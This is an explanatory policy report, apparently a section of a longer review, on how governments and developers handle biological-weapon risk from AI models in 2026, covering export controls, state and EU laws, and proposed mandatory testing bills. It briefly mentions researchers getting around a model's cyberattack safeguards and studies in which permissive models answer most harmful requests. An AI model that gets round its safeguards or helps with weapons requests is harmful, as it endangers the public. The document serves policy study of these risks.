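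Open-weight developers differ in what they publish about biological testing. OpenAI reported its attempts to make gpt-oss more dangerous by retraining it, and Reflection AI published detailed biology results for Beam and 12 rivals. Outsiders such as Reflection and SecureBio have supplied at least some of the public evidence on several leading Chinese models. Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that many developers outside the United States have not made commitments comparable to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. To help narrow this difference, Concordia AI and NTI, a non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, set up a working group on biological evaluations with experts from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States.

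### What a few months are worth

Testing and guarding one company's closed model may seem pointless if a comparable open-weight model will follow within months. Marshall and colleagues similarly argue that a leading model's 96% refusal rate matters far less if an equally capable model refuses 6%. An attacker would not need to combine several models, since the most permissive one in their study answered 95% of the harmful requests.

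This assumes that attackers look for the most useful model, but some may use the one they know. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of trying to extract the poison ricin for an attack. According to The Star, an investigator told the New York Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, the information was already online. Still, safeguards on popular products can stop people who turn to familiar models, and monitoring may reveal them.

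The stronger reply is that the lag gives people time to prepare. If open models stay four months behind and closed ones are well guarded, the public has unguarded access only to the abilities that closed models had four months ago. Tests of a closed model also give warning of what open models may soon be able to do, provided that the developer shares the results with people who can act on them. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has begun giving vetted outside developers access to GPT-Rosalind to build defences against pandemics.

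Computer security offers a precedent. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to a model with strong hacking abilities, and they used the time to find and fix weaknesses in important systems. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls this an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. Biological defences would also take longer than software repairs, which a company can send out in days. Developing a vaccine, stocking protective equipment or getting every seller of synthetic DNA to screen its orders could easily take more than four months.

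## What governments require of AI developers

Developers chose to adopt most of the tests, thresholds and safeguards described so far, and for the most part they can change them when they like. Several governments have begun to limit that freedom. To see how far they have gone, it helps to split regulation into five powers that a government might hold over a company whose model could help someone make a biological weapon:

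- to require a test for biological risk
- to require the company to publish the results
- to require an audit by an outsider
- to halt a release
- to penalise a company that breaks the rules

Medicines regulators hold all five powers in some form. They require trials, control what labels disclose, inspect factories, refuse approval and bring cases against companies that cheat. A government can also hold only some of these powers, and which ones it holds matters. For example, if a law required publication but not testing, a developer that had never tested its model for biological risk could comply by saying so publicly.

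### The American order of June 2026

No federal statute in the United States requires developers to test their models for biological risk. President Biden came closest to such a requirement with an October 2023 executive order, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to report the results of their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

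The White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June 2026, directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Those partners may get the model well before the public does. The order sets no minimum period of access, so a single day would fit its wording.

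The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified benchmarks of their "advanced cyber capabilities". The order does not mention biology. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency are in charge, while the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

A model that is dangerous in biology will often be good at hacking too, so the government may well get early access to it anyway. But a specialised model like OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind could be excellent at biology and mediocre at hacking, and the order doesn't direct anyone to test models' biological capabilities. CAISI does its biological testing under separate agreements with developers.

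The agencies finished the framework by early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a way to test hacking capabilities. The administration has kept the text confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and found the process "productive", but outsiders can't tell from that what the government looked at or found.

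The order also includes a clause stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The clause does not ban licensing, and another clause preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, some of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

### The June suspension

On 12 June 2026 the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, which it had released that week. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls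 against a particular frontier model.

The government was concerned about hacking after researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with cyberattacks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Only days earlier, Anthropic had published its warning about Mythos 5's chemical and biological uplift, but no public account suggests that the warning influenced the government.

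The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for something. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited two grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second ground fits poorly with a letter that applied to all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons.

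A more basic objection is that using a chatbot may not be an export at all. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's parameters or source code. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now.

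The department could reply that access to a model might amount to a slow release of the technology, because a rival can put a huge number of questions to the model and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. However, the rules already exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make handing over a program a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot a release.

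On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter struck down. Three days later the department exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted them for both models. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes commerce secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

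That is close to the language of licensing, and the episode shows that the federal government can, in practice, take a model off the market within a day. OpenAI seems to have learned from it, since it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners when the government asked it to, although Altman complained about "the government picking the customers".

The government could probably do the same over biology, perhaps with a stronger legal basis. The export regulations contain a parallel provision on chemical and biological weapons that lets the department send the same kind of letter, so it would not need to stretch a rule about military intelligence. The Harvard essay also mentions a theory from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. This theory might work for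 biology, since the department already controls some information about producing dangerous pathogens and toxins. However, the department did not rely on it in the letter to Anthropic, and a letter covering a whole model would still raise the question of whether access is an export.

Even on the most generous reading, the power is a poor substitute for a safety rule. It applies only to foreigners, so a developer that could check users' nationality would be free to keep serving an American with violent intentions. It does not require anyone to test a model, and developers have no published standard to meet. The department can also use the power in secret or choose not to use it at all.

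### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Biological risk returned to federal policy on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new official term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers: the companies will monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, an internal team will check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor will assess it, and a board committee will oversee both.

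The White House accord calls for an outside audit that covers biology. The auditor assesses whether the controls are operating properly, not whether a model could guide a novice through making a virus. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

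Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that didn't sign them. In a negligence lawsuit, a victim's lawyer could ask why a developer had skipped an audit that its main competitors had all promised. This gives a careful company a reason to keep its commitments. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker protection against a pandemic than against most harms, because the case would come after the deaths and the damages could easily exceed the company's assets.

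The next federal step may come from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, one of whom chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI, which would put the deadline at 1 February 2027. The group will also look at how agencies learn of AI failures and how they could respond under existing powers. It has no statutory authority of its own, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

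Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of the White House AI task force, suggested in an interview on 12 October that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. This would be firmer than the accord. He also opposed any broad slowdown, according to MeriTalk's summary of the interview, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Such a recommendation would still need a basis in existing law or a new law from Congress.

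### The people who would do the work

Governments need staff who understand biological risk to make good use of their powers over AI developers. By the end of Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a Washington Post report from August 2026 carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how that team shrank after Trump returned to office. Former officials told the Post that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. The people who covered the work included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field.

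The administration also removed all the staff from the White House's pandemic office and shut the National Security Council's health security unit. It reorganised the parts of the intelligence and homeland security departments that dealt with biological threats. Paul Friedrichs, who ran the pandemic office under Biden, said the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared.

The White House did not answer the newspaper's questions about staffing. It said that it was clearly committed to dealing with AI and biological risks, and that Biden's policies had been inadequate despite the number of people who worked on them. By the summer, the administration showed signs of rebuilding. It revived the pandemic office when Ebola spread in Africa, and OpenAI gave the White House and half a dozen agencies a series of briefings on biological risk. In November, Homeland Security Newswire carried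 a headline from the journal Science announcing new federal rules on ordering synthetic DNA. The rules were more than a year late.

The former officials spoke anonymously and had an interest in defending their old jobs, but the office closures are undisputed. An administration that wanted to make its own assessment of a model's biological risk would therefore have to rely on CAISI, a few specialists elsewhere in government, or the developers.

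### State laws

California passed the first American statute aimed at catastrophic risks from the most capable models, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incidents it lists include a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon.

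The casualty figure is low compared with the harms that developers have in mind, such as another COVID-19, but the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed or sickened 22 people, would not have qualified on casualties alone. The law does not define "expert-level assistance".

SB 53 also contains a baseline like those used to measure uplift. It excludes harm from information that was publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer can therefore cite textbooks and websites in its defence, but not a rival's chatbot that gives the same answer. This baseline is stricter than Meta's 2026 baseline, which includes existing AI.

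Large developers must publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments and results, and disclose how much they involved outside evaluators. They may black out trade secrets and details that could endanger the public. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

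None of these requirements specifies a biological test. The developer chooses the tests and the pass marks, and the law requires it to follow its own framework and not to mislead people about the risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This is an improvement, because before 2026 a developer could ignore its own policy without breaking any law written to prevent this. But it also gives developers a reason to be vague. A company can be fined for skipping a 300-volunteer trial it promised to run before each release, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to run "appropriate evaluations".

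Anthropic reworded CB-2 shortly before it judged Mythos 5. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version within 30 days and gives a justification. Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5 would be unlawful only if the company had departed from its framework or made a materially false or misleading statement. An honest but mistaken judgement would probably not count as either.

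New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As first passed, it would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included 100 deaths or serious injuries. That version came closer than any other American law on frontier models to creating a power to halt a release on safety grounds. The governor and legislators later agreed on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the definitions close to California's, including the threshold of 50 people. New York's law is still stricter than California's in other ways: developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. Like California's law, it lets developers choose which biological tests to run.

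Illinois has gone further on audits, which its SB 315 requires every year from 2028. How much they add will depend on the standard auditors use. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework could confirm that Anthropic followed its policy on Mythos 5 without judging whether the model can replace a world-leading specialist. That auditor could still see how many biologists Anthropic had consulted and when it had set its pass marks, which outsiders have struggled to find out.

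Crowell & Moring mention new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which is also the subject of SB 813. Validation could help keep out auditors who are incompetent or too close to their clients, but it doesn't by itself require developers to hire an auditor or require auditors to know biology.

These laws could also be short-lived. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and some members of Congress want to override them with a federal law.

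### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for AI models on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act's preamble lists biological risks and lower barriers to developing weapons among the dangers.

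These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Open-weight models above the threshold are not exempt.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that details how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

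Signatories to the code must assess every covered model for four named risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. The code's definition of this risk covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious people or significantly increase the harm they could do, so it includes both novices with a known virus and skilled teams with a new one. The code lists question sets, red-teaming and studies of human uplift as examples of suitable methods but does not require any particular one.

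Signatories must then compare the results with risk levels they have defined themselves, and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. As in California, the company sets the threshold and applies it first, but in Europe a public authority can disagree. Before release, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report with its evaluations and reasoning. The office can ask for more information, evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can also alert the office to a model that worries them.

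The code also calls for outside evaluators to test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer could not find qualified evaluators despite an early and thorough search. The second exception could matter a lot in biology, because so few people understand both biological weapons and AI evaluation.

Publication is the weakest of Europe's five powers. The company sends its full report to the AI Office but publishes a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk. European officials may therefore learn why OpenAI thinks a model falls short of its Critical level, while European scientists do not.

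The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

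The Act does not require approval before release, so developers who have filed their reports can release a model while the AI Office is still reading them. The office's powers are only a few months old, and their effect will depend largely on whether it can hire people who can tell a sound biological evaluation from a poor one. The Act's "state of the art" standard is demanding because experts disagree about whether a benchmark, a laboratory trial or neither is good evidence of uplift.

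### Biological design tools fall outside

The laws discussed so far were written with chatbots in mind, and most of them probably don't cover biological design tools. The European Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, as a criterion. A biological design tool that turns a desired shape into a protein sequence does none of these things.

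Another obstacle is that even large biological models can fall below the laws' computing thresholds. Evo 2, a model released in 2025 and trained on DNA from across the tree of life, is among the largest of its kind. Training it took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of California's. The Commission can designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, but only if they are general-purpose. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, as many of these tools are.

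Even the largest biological models perform tasks only within biology, and "a wide range of distinct tasks" most naturally means a wider range than that. A court might still be persuaded that these models are general, since one genome model can predict the effects of mutations, find genes and write new sequences.

The law could cover biological design tools indirectly, by regulating the chatbots that operate them. If a covered model can run a protein design program for an amateur, a state-of-the-art evaluation should test the model with that program attached, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. This would address the risk from novices who need a chatbot's help, but not from skilled groups that can run the program themselves. Biden's order, which set a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, was a rare attempt to address that remaining risk, and nobody has replaced it.

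### Britain and China

Britain has no statute on the most capable models. UK AISI tests them by agreement, and a developer that refused would break no law.

In October 2026 the UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organisation with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement gives the lab no role in testing, approving or restricting AI models. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists its first tasks as detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. This work could be very useful in the months before open models catch up with closed ones.

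The companies are mostly contributing credits for using their models, computing, technical support and privileged access, so the lab will be a customer of the firms whose products help to create the risk. This matters little while the lab develops vaccines, but it would be a serious problem if a later government asked the lab to judge those firms.

China regulates chatbots more tightly than any of these jurisdictions does, though its rules mainly concern the content of chatbots' output. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials can keep unregistered services off the market and order providers to correct problems or suspend their services.

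The technical standard behind the assessment sets numerical pass marks. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Its model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark measures the same two kinds of error. A government can evidently write a scored test and make companies take it, at least where officials are confident about which answers they want.

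The 31 risks include discrimination, inciting subversion, promoting terrorism and infringing other people's rights, but there is no separate category for helping someone make a biological weapon. China addresses that risk in its AI Safety Governance Framework, whose 2025 version warns that extremists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. China's 2021 biosecurity law is binding, but it governs laboratories, pathogens and biotechnology research. The rules on chatbots cover services offered to the public inside China, so they restrict a developer less when it publishes a model's weights for people elsewhere to download.

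### The sense in which regulation is absent

The table sets out the five powers as they apply to biological risk from general-purpose models.

| Jurisdiction | Test | Published results | Outside audit | Halt to release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: June order and September accord | Voluntary | Not required | Promised in the accord | None | None |
| US: export controls | None | None | None | Yes, through foreign access; legally disputed | Fines or prison for breaching the controls |
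| US states | Developer's own choice | Summaries (California, New York) | Yearly from 2028 (Illinois) | None in California or New York | Up to $1 million per violation (California), $3 million if repeated (New York) |
| European Union | Required; developer chooses the method | Summary, where necessary | Expected under the code, with exceptions | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
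| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Not required | Voluntary, by UK AISI | None | None |
| China | Required for content, not specifically for biology | Not required | None specific to biology | Officials can block or suspend a public service | Yes, under the rules on content |

A large American developer could test a new model only on an old virology benchmark, declare it below the company's threshold and release it. This would probably comply with the laws of California and New York, unless the developer's published framework had promised better testing. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois might object. No federal official has a duty to check the model for biological risk. An official who was concerned could try to use the export rules, but a court might not agree that they applied. In Europe, the AI Office could reject the evaluation as out of date, examine the model itself, fine the company and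 order it to restrict access, but people might have been using the model for months by then.

Developers above a certain size already have to disclose how they assess biological risk, and in Europe they also have to carry out the assessment. None of these governments has specified a biological test, set the result a model must achieve, and barred release until someone other than the developer has confirmed that result.

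## The argument for mandatory government testing

Several politicians, researchers and advocacy groups want the United States to require biological tests of the most capable models, though each usually argues for only part of the case. The whole argument has five premises:

1. A biological attack could do far more harm than the developer whose model assisted it would ever pay for.
2. Voluntary testing will not reliably prevent such an attack.
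3. Government can test models better than developers do, or can compel developers to allow better tests.
4. The model is a sensible point at which to intervene.
5. The benefit of mandatory testing exceeds its cost to research and competition.

A person can accept some of these premises and still reject the conclusion. For example, someone who distrusts developers' voluntary tests might prefer to regulate companies that sell synthetic DNA.

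### Harm that a developer would never pay for

AI developers answer to their shareholders, so they have little financial reason to consider harm to everyone else. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a paper from Harvard University's Belfer Center, argues that companies will therefore restrain themselves only as far as suits their commercial interests.

Suppose, as an invented example, that releasing a model adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected cost is $10 billion. A company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, even if a court takes everything, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million. Better testing that halved the risk would be worth $5 billion to the world but at most $250 million to the company. A company that considered only its own finances would refuse to spend more than $250 million on the testing.

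Someone who accepts this argument could still prefer to make developers pay for the harm their models cause, instead of requiring government tests. The Belfer Center considers a version in which the law requires developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would charge less for safer models, so developers would have a reason to test them well. For the worst disasters, Congress could copy the American system for nuclear power, in which the industry funds compensation up to a limit and the government guarantees protection beyond it.

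But the public would again bear the cost above that limit, and pandemics are the harms most likely to exceed it. Courts would also have to decide who was responsible when a stranger misused a model. Insurers would have to price an event that has never happened, and they would probably want the same test results that a regulator would.

A sceptic can also object that the argument depends on the one-in-1,000 chance. If the true figure were one in ten million, the expected cost would be $1 million, which is less than the Active Site laboratory trial cost to run. Supporters are right that a small chance of a huge harm deserves attention, but they still need some evidence that the chance isn't negligible, and the trials so far don't settle whether it is.

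### Doubts about voluntary testing

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, praised the cooperation that followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, but said "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm" (Representative Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders in September that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

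Companies can loosen or drop their promises. The Belfer Center points to a clause in OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* that lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a model without equivalent protections. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise in 2026.

The best defence of the voluntary system is its record. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted costly precautions before they had proof that their models were dangerous, and no AI-enabled biological attack is publicly known. The companies can also change a safeguard in days, whereas Congress may take years to change a law.

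However, that record mostly belongs to a few unusually careful companies, and an attacker can use a model from the least careful developer. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of handling a dangerous model properly, the chance that all ten did so would be about 60%. A law that raised each developer's chance to 99% would raise the combined chance to about 90%. But an American law would have little power over a foreign developer that publishes a model's weights and sells nothing in the United States.

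In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to pass a review of their models' cyber and weapons capabilities to be eligible for government contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. This requirement would fall between a promise and a general legal duty. CAISI would lead the reviews, and the rule would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train such models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

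Contracts give the government little leverage over AI developers, though, because a company can stay in business without them. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, but it still released its most capable models later in the year. The group also wants Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department.

### Who would test, and who could stop a release

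Supporters of mandatory testing disagree about what the government should do itself. The table compares five proposals as they stood in mid-November 2026.

| Proposal | Who tests or assesses | Who can block a model | What triggers action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The government, since release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | Any first release or substantial modification of a covered model | Before two House committees |
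| FRONTIER Act | Developers, with licensed private verifiers for the largest | The commerce secretary, for up to 45 or 90 days at a time | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Before two House committees |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A federal evaluation programme | Nobody case by case, but developers that don't take part may not deploy | Failure to take part | In the Senate, awaiting a vote |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers and registered evaluators | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not introduced |
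| Belfer Center's plan | Licensed private auditors | Auditors could impose requirements and fines | Failure to meet safety outcomes set by government | A recommendation only |

The federal bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned that burdensome rules could smother American innovation, and Solender reports that President Trump has gone further in dismissing the urgency of federal regulation.

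### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It is the only proposal in the table under which government experts would examine each covered model before release. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for capabilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension.

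That is much longer than the week SecureBio had with GPT-5.5, and long enough for benchmarks, agent tasks and a good deal of red-teaming. It is too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which took eight weeks. Even with the extension, a trial of that length would leave the NSA only four days to recruit volunteers and analyse the results.

The developer may release the model if the government does not finish its review in time. This protects companies from an agency that delays indefinitely, but an understaffed agency would let models through by default. If six developers each submitted four models a year, the NSA would have to conduct an average of two reviews at once, or four if it always needed the extension. Its expertise is in communications and computer security, so it would need biologists from elsewhere.

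### The FRONTIER Act

A bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would leave testing to companies and regulate the people who check that testing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill, now H.R. 9925, as pending before the House committees on energy and commerce and on science.

What the bill requires depends on the developer's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks. A "large" developer, which has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has revenue above $50 million, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of its compliance. A "very large" developer, with $10 billion in spending and revenue above $5 billion,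 must hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

Verifiers can see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can then suspend development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The secretary must justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing, and a developer that defies it faces fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

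The verifier's standard is hard to apply because the probability of a catastrophe is so uncertain. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a model's risks are acceptably mitigated if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $50 billion. If it has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion pandemic, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes, but if the chance is one in 100, the expected harm is $100 billion and it fails. The top of Righetti's interval for the yearly risk of an engineered epidemic with AI help is almost 100 times the bottom, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

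The emergency power has a similar problem. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which fits a stolen model or a known plot better than it fits the biological risk most experts describe, where a model slightly raises the chance that one of its millions of users will someday succeed in a biological attack. A cautious secretary might decide that such a risk was material but not imminent, and do nothing.

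The bill would also bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. Representative Obernolte's office says this would set a uniform national standard and avoid differing state rules. The bill would displace much of what California, New York and Illinois have just enacted, although its federal duties would replace a good part of it.

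### The other proposals

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would set up a programme at the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced models and would forbid developers to deploy such models unless they took part. Unlike Gottheimer's bill, it would ban deployment when a developer refuses the evaluation, not when a model does badly in it. The two senators were still pressing for a vote in September 2026.

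Anthropic has drafted its own bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report of 16 October that company representatives had shown the draft to lawmakers. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the results and submit to periodic evaluation by organisations registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. As under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

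The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary suspend a model first and defend the order afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the department to persuade a federal judge in Washington before anyone suspends the model. Under the draft, no other part of the government could suspend it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement after the June suspension of its models. Requiring a judge's approval would be a real protection against similar suspensions. But it would also cause delay, and a judge with no training in biology would have to weigh expert evidence under time pressure.

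Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable." He said it was more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It too would override certain state laws.

The Belfer Center's plan resembles the FRONTIER Act but differs on who chooses the auditor. It builds on a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, an economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for the government to set safety goals and license private regulators to enforce them. The Belfer Center warns that these regulators could come to depend on the companies they assess, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Its plan would therefore make developers fund the system without letting them choose or directly pay their auditor, and would limit auditors' ability to take jobs at companies they have audited.

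The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry and to report where their money comes from, but each developer still hires its own verifier. A verifier known for being strict might therefore get few clients.

### Does government have the capacity?

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. He has a point about clearances, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. His argument about capacity is weaker, because the government's own capacity is also limited. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for 2026. The full amount would pay for five trials the size of Active Site's, at $1.9 million each, and leave $500,000 for everything else.

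In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte called that amount insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The Belfer Center says that people with the right skills can earn far more in industry, so a badly funded agency could come to depend on the companies it regulates.

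This is a serious objection to the claim that government would test better, but a weaker one to the claim that government could compel better tests. An official doesn't need a doctorate in virology to require a developer to give outside testers a version of its model without refusals, or six weeks with it instead of one. Nor does an official need one to make the developer set its pass marks before it sees the scores, or let testers publish their conclusions without its approval. The main weaknesses of the present arrangements are in these areas, and a legal duty could fix most of them with a modest staff.

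### Regulating DNA instead of models

The case for intervening at the model depends on advice being a large part of what attackers lack. Critics can reply that attackers also need physical materials, and that controls on materials work whichever model an attacker uses, even an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Synthetic DNA receives the most attention of these materials.

To screen a DNA order, the supplier uses software to compare it with known "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. A vaccine researcher may receive a flagged sequence after this check, but the supplier should refuse an unexplained order from a stranger and report it to the authorities.

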